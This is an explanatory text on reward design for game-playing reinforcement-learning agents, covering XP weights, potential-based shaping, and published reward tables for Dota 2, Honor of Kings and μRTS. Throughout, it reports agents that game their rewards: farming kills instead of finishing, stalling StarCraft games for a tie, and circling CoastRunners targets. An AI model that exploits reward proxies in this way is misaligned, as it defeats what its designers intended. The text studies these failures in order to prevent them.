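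In the toy dungeon, a reward given only once delays the agent but doesn't stop it from leaving. Suppose the agent receives 2 for its first slime and nothing for later ones. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the door returns 8.18. Killing one slime first delays the door by five steps, to step 25, but returns 9.68, so the best policy makes the detour. Further kills add no reward, so the agent then goes to the door.

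What an agent can exploit changes along the same scale:

| Reward | What it takes to get the first reward | Ways to collect it without reaching the goal | Most it can collect that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running XP count | One kill | Repeating easy kills | No limit unless the episode ends |
| Milestones rewarded once | The first milestone | Taking milestones that lead nowhere, or stopping after the last one | The sum of the milestones |
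| Win only | A whole game won | Winning by a route the designer didn't mean | The value of one win |

Milestones limit the total reward an agent can collect only if the environment rewards each one once. An agent rewarded for entering a building, for example, can collect the reward repeatedly if it can walk out and in again. Milestones also need to lie on the way to the goal, or the agent may make a wasteful detour to reach them. If two milestones are far apart, the agent still faces the long stretch without reward that they were meant to remove.

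### Winning in a way the designer didn't mean

In the 2017 StarCraft experiments, the most successful agent trained with a win-or-loss reward never won a game, but it learned to avoid constant losses. It played Terran, a faction whose buildings can fly, and lifted its buildings out of the enemy's reach. This made it hard for the built-in opponent to destroy them all within the 30-minute limit, so the game ended in a tie, worth 0 instead of −1.

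Vinyals and colleagues wanted agents that could win, but this one had learned to stall. Their reward ranked a tie above a loss, as most players would, so stalling for a tie earned the agent more than losing. Scoring ties as losses would have removed the incentive to stall. But the difference between a tie and a loss was the only part of the reward the agent had managed to learn from, and without it, an agent that never won would have received −1 in every game and learned nothing.

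A win can also be misleading. Other StarCraft agents handed control to the game's built-in AI, so any win could be due more to that AI than to anything the agent had learned. Vinyals and colleagues warn that StarCraft's built-in opponents follow narrow strategies that are easy to exploit, so an agent could learn to beat one of them without becoming good at the game.

If the goal is to play well against people, beating the opponents available in training is itself a proxy. In March 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent defeated other programs but played poorly against humans. OpenAI then varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat human players.

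## Setting the weight of experience points

An agent for a long game is often rewarded both for progress, such as gaining XP, and for winning. Its designer must then decide how much one XP should be worth relative to a win. The toy dungeon is simple enough that the designer can calculate the answer exactly.

### The break-even weight in the toy dungeon

The agent can walk straight to the door and arrive at step 20, or it can stay and kill a slime every 5 steps. Let w be the weight, meaning the reward per XP. Each kill then gives a reward of 2w, and the two returns are

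leaving at once = 10γ²⁰

farming for ever = 2w(γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + …) = 2wγ⁵/(1 − γ⁵)

With γ = 0.99, leaving at once gives a discounted return of 8.18 and farming forever gives 38.8w, so farming has the higher return once the weight w exceeds about 0.21. At that weight, the reward for a kill is 0.42, only about 4% of the reward for the door.

The break-even weight is this low because waiting reduces the door's value so little. Killing one slime delays the door by five steps, and discounting over those steps lowers its value by about 5%, or 0.40. A kill worth more than 0.40 is therefore worth the delay. The agent then faces the same choice again, so if the first kill was worthwhile, the next one is too, and it is never best to kill, say, ten slimes and then leave.

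Setting the two returns equal gives a formula for the break-even weight:

w = 5γ¹⁵(1 − γ⁵)

| γ | Leaving at once | Farming for ever | Break-even w | One kill at that weight, as a share of the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.88w | 0.42 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 3.58 | 6.84w | 0.52 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 38.8w | 0.21 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.80 | 399w | 0.025 | 0.5% |

When γ is close to 1, the break-even weight is roughly 25(1 − γ), so if the horizon is ten times as long, the weight must be about a tenth as large. With OpenAI Five's discount factor of about 0.99984, the break-even weight in this dungeon would be 0.004. Shortening the horizon allows a larger weight only up to a point, because an agent with γ = 0.9 places little value on a door 20 steps away. No discount factor makes a weight above 0.53 safe here.

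With a time limit of 1,000 steps instead of a discount, delay doesn't reduce the reward for reaching the door. The agent needs 20 steps to get there, which leaves time for 196 kills. Any positive weight, even 0.001, therefore makes it best to farm first and leave at the last moment. If w is above 1.25, the agent does better never to leave, because the four slimes it could kill in the last 20 steps are worth more than the door.

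Even a very small XP weight can be enough for learning if the training system rescales rewards, as many do. Berner and colleagues, for example, divided OpenAI Five's rewards by a running estimate of how much they varied. Until an agent first reaches the door, XP is its only reward, so rescaling can make a small XP reward large enough to guide it. Once the agent finds the door, the door's reward will outweigh XP.

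Designers can also leave the XP weight alone and raise the reward for winning, since only the ratio between the two affects the best policy. However, in *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) kept the rewards for winning and losing moderate because, anecdotally, large rewards make learning worse. Some systems also clip rewards. With a maximum of 1, for instance, a win worth 10 would count the same as a reward of 1.

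### Rewarding the same event more than once

In real games, one event can raise several counters. In Dota 2, the player who lands the killing blow (the "last hit") on one of the enemy's minor units gets gold and XP. If the reward includes gold, XP and a last-hit bonus, the agent receives three rewards for one action.

OpenAI published its reward weights for Dota 2 in 2018, and Berner and colleagues published a later table. These are some of the entries:

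| Event | 2018 table | Later table |
|---|---|---|
| Each XP gained | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Last hit on a minor unit | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Own hero's death | −1 | −1 |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Winning | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leaving the assigned lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |

According to OpenAI's notes, the −0.6 weight for killing an enemy hero only reduces a total reward that remains positive, because the agent also gets a lot of gold and XP for the kill. Berner and colleagues give the same reason for the −0.16 on last hits, and put the total at about 0.4. The gold and XP from a typical last hit must therefore be worth about 0.56. In an invented example, 60 gold (worth 0.36) and 100 XP (worth 0.20) would give exactly 0.56.

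With the 2018 weight of +0.16, the same last hit would give 0.72, or 80% more. The 2018 notes describe the last-hit reward as a supplement to the gold and XP, and explain a negative sign only for hero kills. Each version of the last-hit weight fits its own notes, which suggests that OpenAI changed it on purpose, although one of the tables may contain a typing error.

The last three rows differ mostly in how OpenAI wrote them down. In 2018 a standing building contributed its weight times (1 + 2 × its remaining fraction of health), so destroying an intact first-tier tower removed three times 0.75, or 2.25. The 2018 reward for winning was also more than the 2.5 in the table, because the enemy's main building had its own weight. Together they came to 10, which the later table reaches with 5 for winning and 5 for the main building's health. If the 2018 lane penalty of −0.02 was per step, it comes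 to −0.15 per second, because OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second. Someone copying weights from a published table needs to check what each number multiplies.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each kill affects only kills, whereas lowering the gold and XP weights would have made every source of gold and XP less valuable, including the ones the agent should pursue. The drawback is that the deduction takes the same amount from a valuable kill as from a poor one. Killing a unit that gave 10 gold and 30 XP would be worth 0.12 before the deduction and −0.04 after it, so an agent would have a reason to spare the unit.

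An event's real weight is the sum of all the rewards it triggers, and that sum is the number to compare with the reward for winning.

### Adjusting for time, opponents and teammates

Berner and colleagues changed the rewards in OpenAI Five's reward table in three ways before training on them, so the table doesn't show what an experience point was worth to the agent during play.

Heroes in Dota 2 become much stronger during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one minor unit early on can later kill several with one stroke, so most of the reward would come late and training would neglect the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

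0.6^(T/10)

where T is the time in minutes since the game began. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.10, and an XP is worth 0.0002 instead of 0.002. At the start, the 5 for winning equals 2,500 XP. After 45 minutes it equals about 25,000. The 2018 version applied the factor to all rewards, so a late win would have shrunk along with everything else.

The adjustment was meant to balance the early and late parts of the game, but it also limits farming. An agent that gained XP at a constant rate forever would collect only as much reward as it would in about 20 minutes at full weight. Heroes gain XP faster as they grow, so the limit in a real game would be higher.

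The second adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If both teams farm at the same rate, every hero's reward for farming is zero. To earn a positive reward, the agent must gain more than the enemy, either by farming faster or by interfering with the enemy's farming. The adjustment also gives the agent a reason to defend its towers without a separate reward for defense, because the enemy is rewarded for destroying them. It doesn't work in a single-player game like the toy dungeon, where the slimes don't collect XP.

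The third adjustment shares rewards within the team. Berner and colleagues call the degree of sharing team spirit, written τ, and compute each hero's reward as

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero gains 100 XP, worth 0.2, and its four teammates gain nothing. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.152 and each teammate 0.012. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.04. OpenAI Five raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over training. It started low because it is easier to learn which actions help when the reward goes mainly to the hero that acted. A hero's reward for its own XP therefore fell to a fifth of the listed weight. The reward for winning didn't fall, because every hero on the team receives it in full.

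Berner and colleagues say they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing the best policy, but that its guarantees don't apply to their reward. They wrote the reward at the start of the project, using what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes later. The agent trained with it beat the world champions, which is good evidence for the reward as a whole in this game, but not for any single weight in it.

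### Two tables for Honor of Kings

*Honor of Kings*, a mobile game from Tencent, resembles Dota 2. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained agents for the game's one-against-one mode with a reward inspired by OpenAI's. Tencent researchers later opened the game to other researchers, and *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a basic set of rewards that users can change.

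| Event | Ye and colleagues (2019) | Wei and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Each XP gained | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Killing the enemy hero | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Own hero's death | −1 | −1 |

Like OpenAI's, both tables give XP a small positive weight and kills a negative one. A kill makes up for its deduction if it brings a total of 62.5 units of gold and XP under the 2019 weights, or 100 under the 2022 weights. This small change in the weights makes kills noticeably less rewarding.

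Ye and colleagues also subtract the opponent's reward, which makes a kill worth more. The opponent loses 1 for dying, so the agent gains 1. With the −0.5, a kill comes to +0.5 before any gold or XP. But last hits get an extra +0.5 in the 2019 table, which adds to the double counting instead of offsetting it.

The 2019 table has no separate entry for winning. The closest is a weight of 10 on the health of the turrets and the base, whose destruction ends the game. Ye and colleagues report that in matches against a professional player with the hero DiaoChan, their agent gained 900 XP a minute and the player 573, in games that averaged 6 minutes 56 seconds. Each XP has a weight of 0.008, so the agent's XP adds up to about 50 over an average game, five times the weight on the base. Subtracting the professional's XP still leaves about 18.

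Discounting reduces the base's influence further. Ye and colleagues say their discount factor halves the value of a reward about every 46 seconds. A reward of 10 at the end of a seven-minute game is therefore worth about 0.02 at the start.

The agent still won all three of those games, and Ye and colleagues' agents won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches. An agent can learn to win even when XP outweighs winning in its reward, provided that gaining XP helps it win. In *Honor of Kings*, XP makes the hero stronger, and an opponent is always trying to gain more of it. In the toy dungeon, the slimes don't compete with the agent for XP, and killing them brings it no nearer to the door.

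### Small rewards that arrive often

The XP totals in *Honor of Kings* show why a weight means little without a count. What matters over an episode is

total reward from a source = weight × amount per event × number of events

OpenAI's lane penalty is another example. At −0.15 per second, a minute in the wrong lane subtracts 9 from the reward before adjustments, nearly as much as the 10 given for winning.

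Huang and colleagues ran into the problem in μRTS, a small strategy game in which players harvest resources, build units and attack each other. They gave their agents 10 points for winning, −10 for losing, 1 for each resource harvested, worker produced or valid attack, and 4 for each combat unit produced. They point out that an agent could collect more from these smaller rewards than from winning. Harvesting ten resources earns as much as a win, and producing three combat units earns more. The agent also receives the attack reward when it orders the attack, before the attack has any effect.

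The discount factor of 0.99 gives small, early rewards even more relative weight. A win 230 steps away is worth slightly less than one resource harvested now.

Four training runs with the same method often earned almost the same total reward but had drastically different win records. Huang and colleagues also compared agents that gave orders to one unit at a time with agents that gave orders across the whole map at once. The whole-map agents collected much more reward through real economic progress, harvesting better and building more barracks and combat units, but they won about as often as the others.

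The reward was still useful. Huang and colleagues' best agent won 91% of its evaluation games against a pool of existing μRTS programs, after about 60 hours of training on one machine. They picked the weights by hand with very little tuning. They used win records to choose which trained agents to evaluate, so a high reward total from harvesting didn't count in an agent's favour.

Frequent rewards can also keep an agent from learning to earn rarer ones, even when they don't change the best policy. *SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021), a set of games for testing agents that read text, combined three NetHack tasks: raising the score, collecting gold and exploring the map. Each episode had one task, chosen at random and named in a line of text given to the agent, so the best policy was to do well at all three. With each task's original reward, however, the agent learned only to explore,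 because exploring brings rewards far more often than the other two tasks.

Zhong and colleagues gave each task the same reward scale. A person played each task ten times, trying to score as high as possible within 50 steps, and the average score became the threshold for that task. The agent received a reward of 1 for exceeding the threshold and −1 if the episode ended before it did. They say this balanced the tasks but publish no figures for the comparison. Their basic agent passed the threshold in about 24% of test episodes, compared with 78% for a human expert.

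A designer could treat XP the same way, as a milestone that is rewarded once when the agent reaches a chosen total. This removes the advantage XP has from being earned often, but the agent then gets no direct reward for XP beyond that total.

### Why a small reward is not always a safe one

A common-sense rule is to make every added reward smaller than the smallest reward for the real goal. Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs*, applied it to text adventures, in which players type commands and read what happens. They used the steps of a perfect walkthrough as checkpoints and rewarded the agent for performing the right action in the right situation. They kept each of these rewards below the game's smallest so that they wouldn't overpower the game's own.

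With the checkpoints, an agent trained from scratch needed about 1,270 steps to finish the game *9:05*, compared with 1,920 without them. In the harder horror games, agents without checkpoints didn't learn to finish.

The rule fails in the toy dungeon because it limits the size of each reward but not how many times the agent can collect it. The smallest real reward there is the 10 for the door. A weight of 0.25 gives 0.5 per kill, a twentieth of that, which easily satisfies the rule. But with γ = 0.99, farming forever is worth 9.7, while leaving is worth only 8.18.

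Even rewards that the agent can collect only once may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. The shortened version of *Anchorhead* that Ammanabrolu and Riedl used takes at least 39 steps to complete, and the most reward an agent could collect in it was 43. Their other text adventures show a similar pattern, which suggests that the checkpoints supplied most of the total. This was fairly harmless in these games because the checkpoints lay on the route to the end, and an agent that collected them all had finished.

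A safer rule compares totals. The designer looks for the most reward an agent could collect without reaching the goal, and checks that it is less than what the agent would give up by not going there. For a source that gives a reward r every k steps, the most it can give is

rγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

With no discounting and a limit of T steps, a source that gives reward r every k steps yields a total of about r × T/k. If that total is too large, the designer can lower r, make the source run out, reward it only once, or cap the total, as one Pokémon Red project did with its reward for levels.

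This comparison rules out weights that make it best never to reach the goal, but it still allows weights that reward delay. In the undiscounted dungeon with a time limit of 1,000 steps and a weight of 0.001, all the slimes together are worth 0.39, far less than the door, yet the agent still kills every one it has time for before leaving. A small penalty per step can remove the reason to delay if it is larger than what the agent gains per step by farming, which is 0.0004 here.

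### Weights found by trial and error

Few designers calculate their weights, and many instead train an agent, watch what it does, change a number and train again. Booth and colleagues studied this process in their experiment with the hungry agent, where the experts had only four numbers to set, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

More than half of the experts still got the reward wrong, although they could see how their agents behaved. One reason is that a training run shows only the behavior one algorithm learned with one set of settings. Booth and colleagues found, in the expert study and in separate computer experiments, that designers can fit a reward so closely to the algorithm and settings used to tune it that it works less well with others.

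In the toy dungeon, this can happen through the discount factor alone. Suppose a designer tunes the XP weight with γ = 0.99 and chooses 0.1. Farming forever is worth 3.9 and leaving is worth 8.2, so the agent leaves. A second researcher, testing a new algorithm, copies the weight but uses γ = 0.999. Farming is now worth 40 and leaving 9.8, so the best policy is to keep farming slimes, and the researcher might well blame the algorithm for this behavior.

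A weak algorithm can also hide a bad weight. An agent that never learns to kill slimes reliably may leave by the door even when farming them would earn more. Someone who later switches to a better algorithm or trains for longer will get a worse result from the same reward.

The study used a small grid world, so it doesn't show how often published weights for large games have this problem. The risk also exists within a single project. OpenAI Five's horizon became 14 times as long during training. In the toy dungeon, the same increase would cut the break-even weight to about a fourteenth when γ is close to 1. Designers who lengthen the horizon to help an agent plan should therefore check again whether the agent would get more reward by farming.

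## Adding progress rewards without changing the best strategy

When a designer rewards XP directly, the safe weight depends on the discount factor, the time limit and the supply of easy kills. Another way of adding the reward keeps the best policy the same at any weight.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a function Φ (the Greek letter phi) that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. A state is the whole situation in the game, including the character's position and XP. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

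F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the game's own reward. This is potential-based shaping. The theorem has two halves. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the rest of the game is like. And no other extra reward that depends only on the transition (the state before, the action and the state after) has this guarantee for every game.

Similarly, someone who earns money for every metre they climb and pays it back for every metre they descend can't profit from walking in circles.

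### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. If the first step's reward is undiscounted, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Only the two ends survive, as Grześ (2017) writes out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*:

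shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

(The toy dungeon discounts the first step too, which multiplies everything here by γ and changes no comparison.)

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it is in s₀ before it acts, but it can affect γᴺΦ(s_N). If the episode never ends, this term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, the designer has to make the term zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

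The same cancellation happens from any state in the middle of a game. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, shows that shaping lowers the expected return of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between their returns stay the same. A policy within, say, 0.1 of the best shaped return is therefore also within 0.1 of the best original return, which is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

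### Why no other form is always safe

If an extra reward can't be written as a discounted change in potential, then (with γ below 1) two equally long routes between the same two states can earn different totals of it. Someone could build a game where the agent must choose between those routes and the real reward slightly favours the one with the smaller extra total. The extra reward would then reverse the agent's choice.

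This claim covers all possible games, so other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular one. With γ = 0.99, a plain XP reward with a weight of 0.1 is harmless in the toy dungeon because it is below the break-even weight, but the designer has to know the dungeon to work that out. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the result by proving that potential-based shaping is still the only safe reward to add when the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of possible game rules. Knowing a little about a game may therefore not be enough to justify another kind of bonus.

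### The corrected XP reward

To apply the theorem to XP, let the potential be Φ = w × XP. The plain and corrected rewards are then

plain: w(XP′ − XP)

corrected: w(γXP′ − XP)

where XP′ is the total after the step. The plain reward already looks like a change in potential, and the only thing missing is the γ. But on a step without a kill, the plain reward is 0 and the corrected one is −(1 − γ)w × XP. Holding XP now has a running cost. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1, an agent with 10 XP loses 0.1 on every step that it doesn't kill anything.

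In the toy dungeon, one round of farming takes five steps and adds 2 XP. For an agent that starts the round with x XP, the corrected rewards add up to

2γw − 5(1 − γ)wx

or 1.98w − 0.05wx when γ is 0.99. (This ignores discounting within the round, which makes little difference.) The first round earns 1.98w. At about 40 XP, after 20 kills, a round earns nothing, and at 100 XP it loses 3.02w. The weight multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on where the turning point lies.

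The agent can't avoid the later losses by stopping at 40 XP, because it loses 0.4w for each step it stands still. Farming forever adds exactly zero in total, because the early gains and the later losses cancel. XP has no upper bound here, but every five steps it grows by only 2 while γᴺ shrinks by about 5%, so the leftover term shrinks to zero.

These are the returns for three policies at a weight of 1, nearly five times the break-even weight for the plain reward:

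| Policy | Plain XP reward | Corrected, Φ = 0 at the door | Corrected, Φ left at w × XP at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Kill 15 slimes, then leave | 24.4 | 3.85 | 15.3 |
| Farm for ever | 38.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, leaving immediately is best at any weight. An agent that kills slimes first gets only the reward of 10 for the door, and that reward is discounted more because it comes later.

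The running penalty doesn't discourage an agent from building up strength when it needs to, because the penalty is part of a total that comes to zero. Suppose a guard at the door kills the agent half the time, and killing one slime first raises the agent's chance of getting through from 50% to 60%. Leaving at once is then worth 50% of 8.18, or 4.09, and killing one slime first is worth 60% of 7.78, or 4.67. The best policy is to kill the slime first, because doing so improves the agent's chance at the door. XP keep whatever value they have for reaching the goal and lose only the value that the designer's bonus added.

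### What has to happen when an episode ends

The middle column depends on the potential being zero once the agent goes through the door. On that last step the agent receives 10 − w × XP, which is −20 with 30 XP and a weight of 1. The subtraction only takes back what the agent gained from its XP earlier, so the agent isn't punished overall for finishing with a strong character.

The last column shows the result of leaving this out. The agent keeps the discounted value of its final XP, and its best policy is to kill 15 slimes before leaving. The mistake is harmless below a weight of about 0.26, so it is easy to miss when testing with small weights.

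Grześ gives an example with two exits. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first exit has the higher shaped reward for any γ above about 0.10. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but he explains that this fails because the states one step before the exits can have the same difference in potential. In the toy dungeon, that proposal would also let the agent keep the reward for its XP. The potential itself has to be zero at the end, so that the final step takes back the remaining shaping reward.

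The final state's potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. Grześ points out that this applies only to the episode that stops there. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue.

If the potential is zero at the door but not when time runs out, the error matters most when the time limit is short. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that farms until the end has 40 XP and keeps a discounted bonus of 14.5w, which beats leaving at once for any weight w above about 0.56. With a limit of 1,000 steps, it keeps only 0.017w, because discounting removes nearly all of the bonus.

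Some training software treats a time limit as an interruption and adds the agent's estimate of the return it would have collected if play had continued. Shaping has already lowered that estimate by Φ(s), so in this case the designer should leave the potential as it is.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the plain and corrected rewards differ only on the final step. With the plain reward, the agent gains by ending with as much XP as possible, which is why even a tiny weight made it farm until the last moment. The corrected reward subtracts the XP reward the agent has collected on the final step, so every route that reaches the door in time returns exactly 10. The agent then has no reason to farm. It also has no reason to hurry, because the original reward didn't favor faster routes and shaping doesn't change that.

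With several learning agents, shaping usually aims to preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A wrong potential at the end of the game can change these equilibria. Grześ reports earlier proofs that potential-based shaping preserves them, then shows that this can fail in a game of fixed length. In his example, the first of two agents can take a safe option worth 9 or try for 10, which they get only if their next choices match. If the choices don't match, they get −10. A large enough potential on the −10 outcome turns failing to match into an equilibrium.

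### Choosing a potential that helps

Under the theorem, any potential leaves the best strategy unchanged, even one that doesn't help the agent learn. XP are nearly useless as a potential in the toy dungeon because they don't indicate how close the agent is to the door. They may even slow learning, since the first kill earns an immediate reward of 1.98w and the agent can't learn that it must give this back until it reaches the door.

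The ideal potential, according to Klassen's slides, is the return that the best policy would get from each state. In the toy dungeon, that is 10γᵈ⁻¹ for an agent d steps from the door, again leaving the first step undiscounted. Every step toward the door, including the last, then gives a total reward of 0, and every other step gives a negative reward. At the start, a step spent fighting gives about −0.08. The agent can therefore tell a good step from a bad one without waiting to see whether it reaches the door.

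A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent on a grid must pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential estimates the number of steps left from the number of flags collected. This turns milestones into shaping rewards, since collecting a flag raises the potential, but the agent can gain from this only by finishing sooner.

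When the only reward is for winning, the ideal potential mostly measures the chance of winning, so an estimate of that chance is a natural potential for a long game. The *BALROG* progress measure for NetHack is one such estimate. An agent rewarded for it directly could exploit it by running downstairs with a beginner's character. If the measure were used as a potential instead, the agent would gain credit for each new level and lose that credit when the character died. A bad estimate would then waste training time, but it wouldn't make running downstairs the best policy.

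Several standard algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose Q-values start out higher by Φ. Using w × XP as a potential is thus like starting the agent with a guess that each XP is worth w, which experience can then correct. Potential-based shaping is therefore, in effect, a way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints somewhere other than the reward.

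The agent's other starting estimates therefore matter too. Müller and Kudenko find in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the game's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase it. For example, at a weight of 1, an agent with 10 XP loses 0.1 for each step it walks toward the door. If all its estimates started at 0, walking soon looks worse than anything it hasn't tried, and the agent may turn back before it finds the door.

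The main benefit of potential-based shaping may be easier tuning rather than faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with ordinary extra rewards for teaching a two-legged humanoid robot to run. Potential-based shaping was only marginally faster, but it was much more robust, which made the extra rewards easier to tune. This may be because, as in the toy dungeon, a badly chosen weight on the corrected reward can slow training but can't change which policy is best.

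### Where the guarantee stops

Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it doesn't correct mistakes in that reward. For the StarCraft II agent that learned to stall for a tie, adding a potential for workers or soldiers might have helped it learn to win, but a tie would still have been worth more than a loss. Likewise, if the NetHack score is the main reward, adding a potential for depth doesn't make collecting points on the upper levels any less worthwhile.

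The cancellation also works only if the rewards reach the learning algorithm unaltered, so clipping breaks it. If the training system limits every reward in the toy dungeon to between −1 and 1, the first kill gives 1 instead of 1.98, and going through the door gives 1 whether or not there is a deduction for the agent's XP. At a weight of 1, killing one slime and then leaving returns 1.40, compared with 0.82 for leaving at once.

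The γ in the shaping reward must also match the discount factor the agent is training with. The plain XP reward is equivalent to the shaping formula with γ = 1, which doesn't match an agent that discounts at 0.99. A project that lengthens the horizon during training, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, would have to update the shaping reward each time the horizon changes.

Finally, the theorem is about the best policy, and training may stop long before the agent finds it. Two agents whose rewards favor the same best policy can behave very differently after a day of training. How much this matters has to be measured in experiments, and the most relevant ones use a different kind of extra reward.

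### Extending the guarantee to exploration bonuses

Many agents for long games receive a bonus for exploring, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to these methods, notes that these bonuses may not have the potential-based form and so may change the best policy. The size of a bonus usually depends on what the agent has already seen during training, so it can't be calculated from the game state alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a known failure called the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent prefers a random, endlessly novel part of the environment to the real reward.

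*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced a way to convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) added a more general version, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). As in the dungeon door example, later deductions, adjusted for discounting, cancel the bonuses before the episode ends. In a small maze with a locked door, GRM could speed up learning compared with either the unconverted bonus or no bonus. In a second test, GRM kept the agent moving toward the original best policy, even though the unconverted bonus would have changed which policy was best.

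In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, looked more closely at how the agents behaved. They used five maps from MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes where the agent gets a reward only if it succeeds, and a larger one if it succeeds sooner. They chose mostly maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare agents trained with and without one.

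The experiments tested three bonuses, each with and without GRM, with ten agents trained for each combination. The state-count bonus is 1/√N for a state the agent has seen N times. The maximum-entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses additional neural networks to reward curiosity.

The results for reward were mixed. On the smaller of two maps with a locked door, two of the ten agents without a bonus failed to learn. All three bonuses led to high rewards sooner, but adding GRM delayed this. On the larger version, only agents with the state-count bonus learned the task, four of ten without GRM and six of ten with it. In a map of four connected rooms, every method except maximum entropy with GRM did worse on average than no bonus, probably because the bonuses distracted the agents from looking for the goal.

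Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how far each bonus changed where the agents spent their time, compared with agents trained without one. A value of 0 means no difference and 2 means no overlap:

| Bonus | Locked door (small) | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| State count with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
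| Maximum entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

If training had reflected the guarantee, GRM should have lowered the numbers. It lowered them in five of the twelve comparisons and raised them in the other seven. On the four-room layout that the researchers examined in detail, agents with the state-count bonus and GRM rarely went near the goal.

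This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agents trained without a bonus hadn't found the best policy either, so behaving differently from them was sometimes an improvement. In the empty room, for example, maximum entropy with GRM produced the ideal route. Several routes can also be equally good, and agents trained in the same way may settle on different ones. Comparing the no-bonus agents with each other would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but the published table doesn't include that comparison.

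Training was also short, but the paper gives inconsistent totals of 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places. Its settings (16 copies of the game, 128 frames each per round, 1,000 rounds) multiply to about 2 million. The study it follows used 40 million frames.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect that with enough time the state-count bonus would lead to the same policy even without GRM, because the bonus shrinks as states become familiar. An uncorrected XP reward doesn't shrink, since killing the thousandth slime gives as much XP as killing the first. Longer training therefore only makes an agent better at collecting XP.

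## Recognising the ways agents collect points without progressing

A reward graph can't show whether an agent is getting better at farming points or at playing the game. Researchers have usually discovered the difference by watching the agent play. The cases they describe differ in what lets the agent keep earning points, and the right fix depends on that.

### Sources that renew themselves

Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for getting round it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

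The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat hits them, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% above that of human players. That score was also higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally, so longer training would not have brought the agent back to the race.

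OpenAI suggested several remedies, such as imitating human players or having people rate a few episodes, but described no attempt to apply them to this game. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same reward might have been harmless if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A designer therefore has to know where the targets are and how soon they return, as well as the scoring rule.

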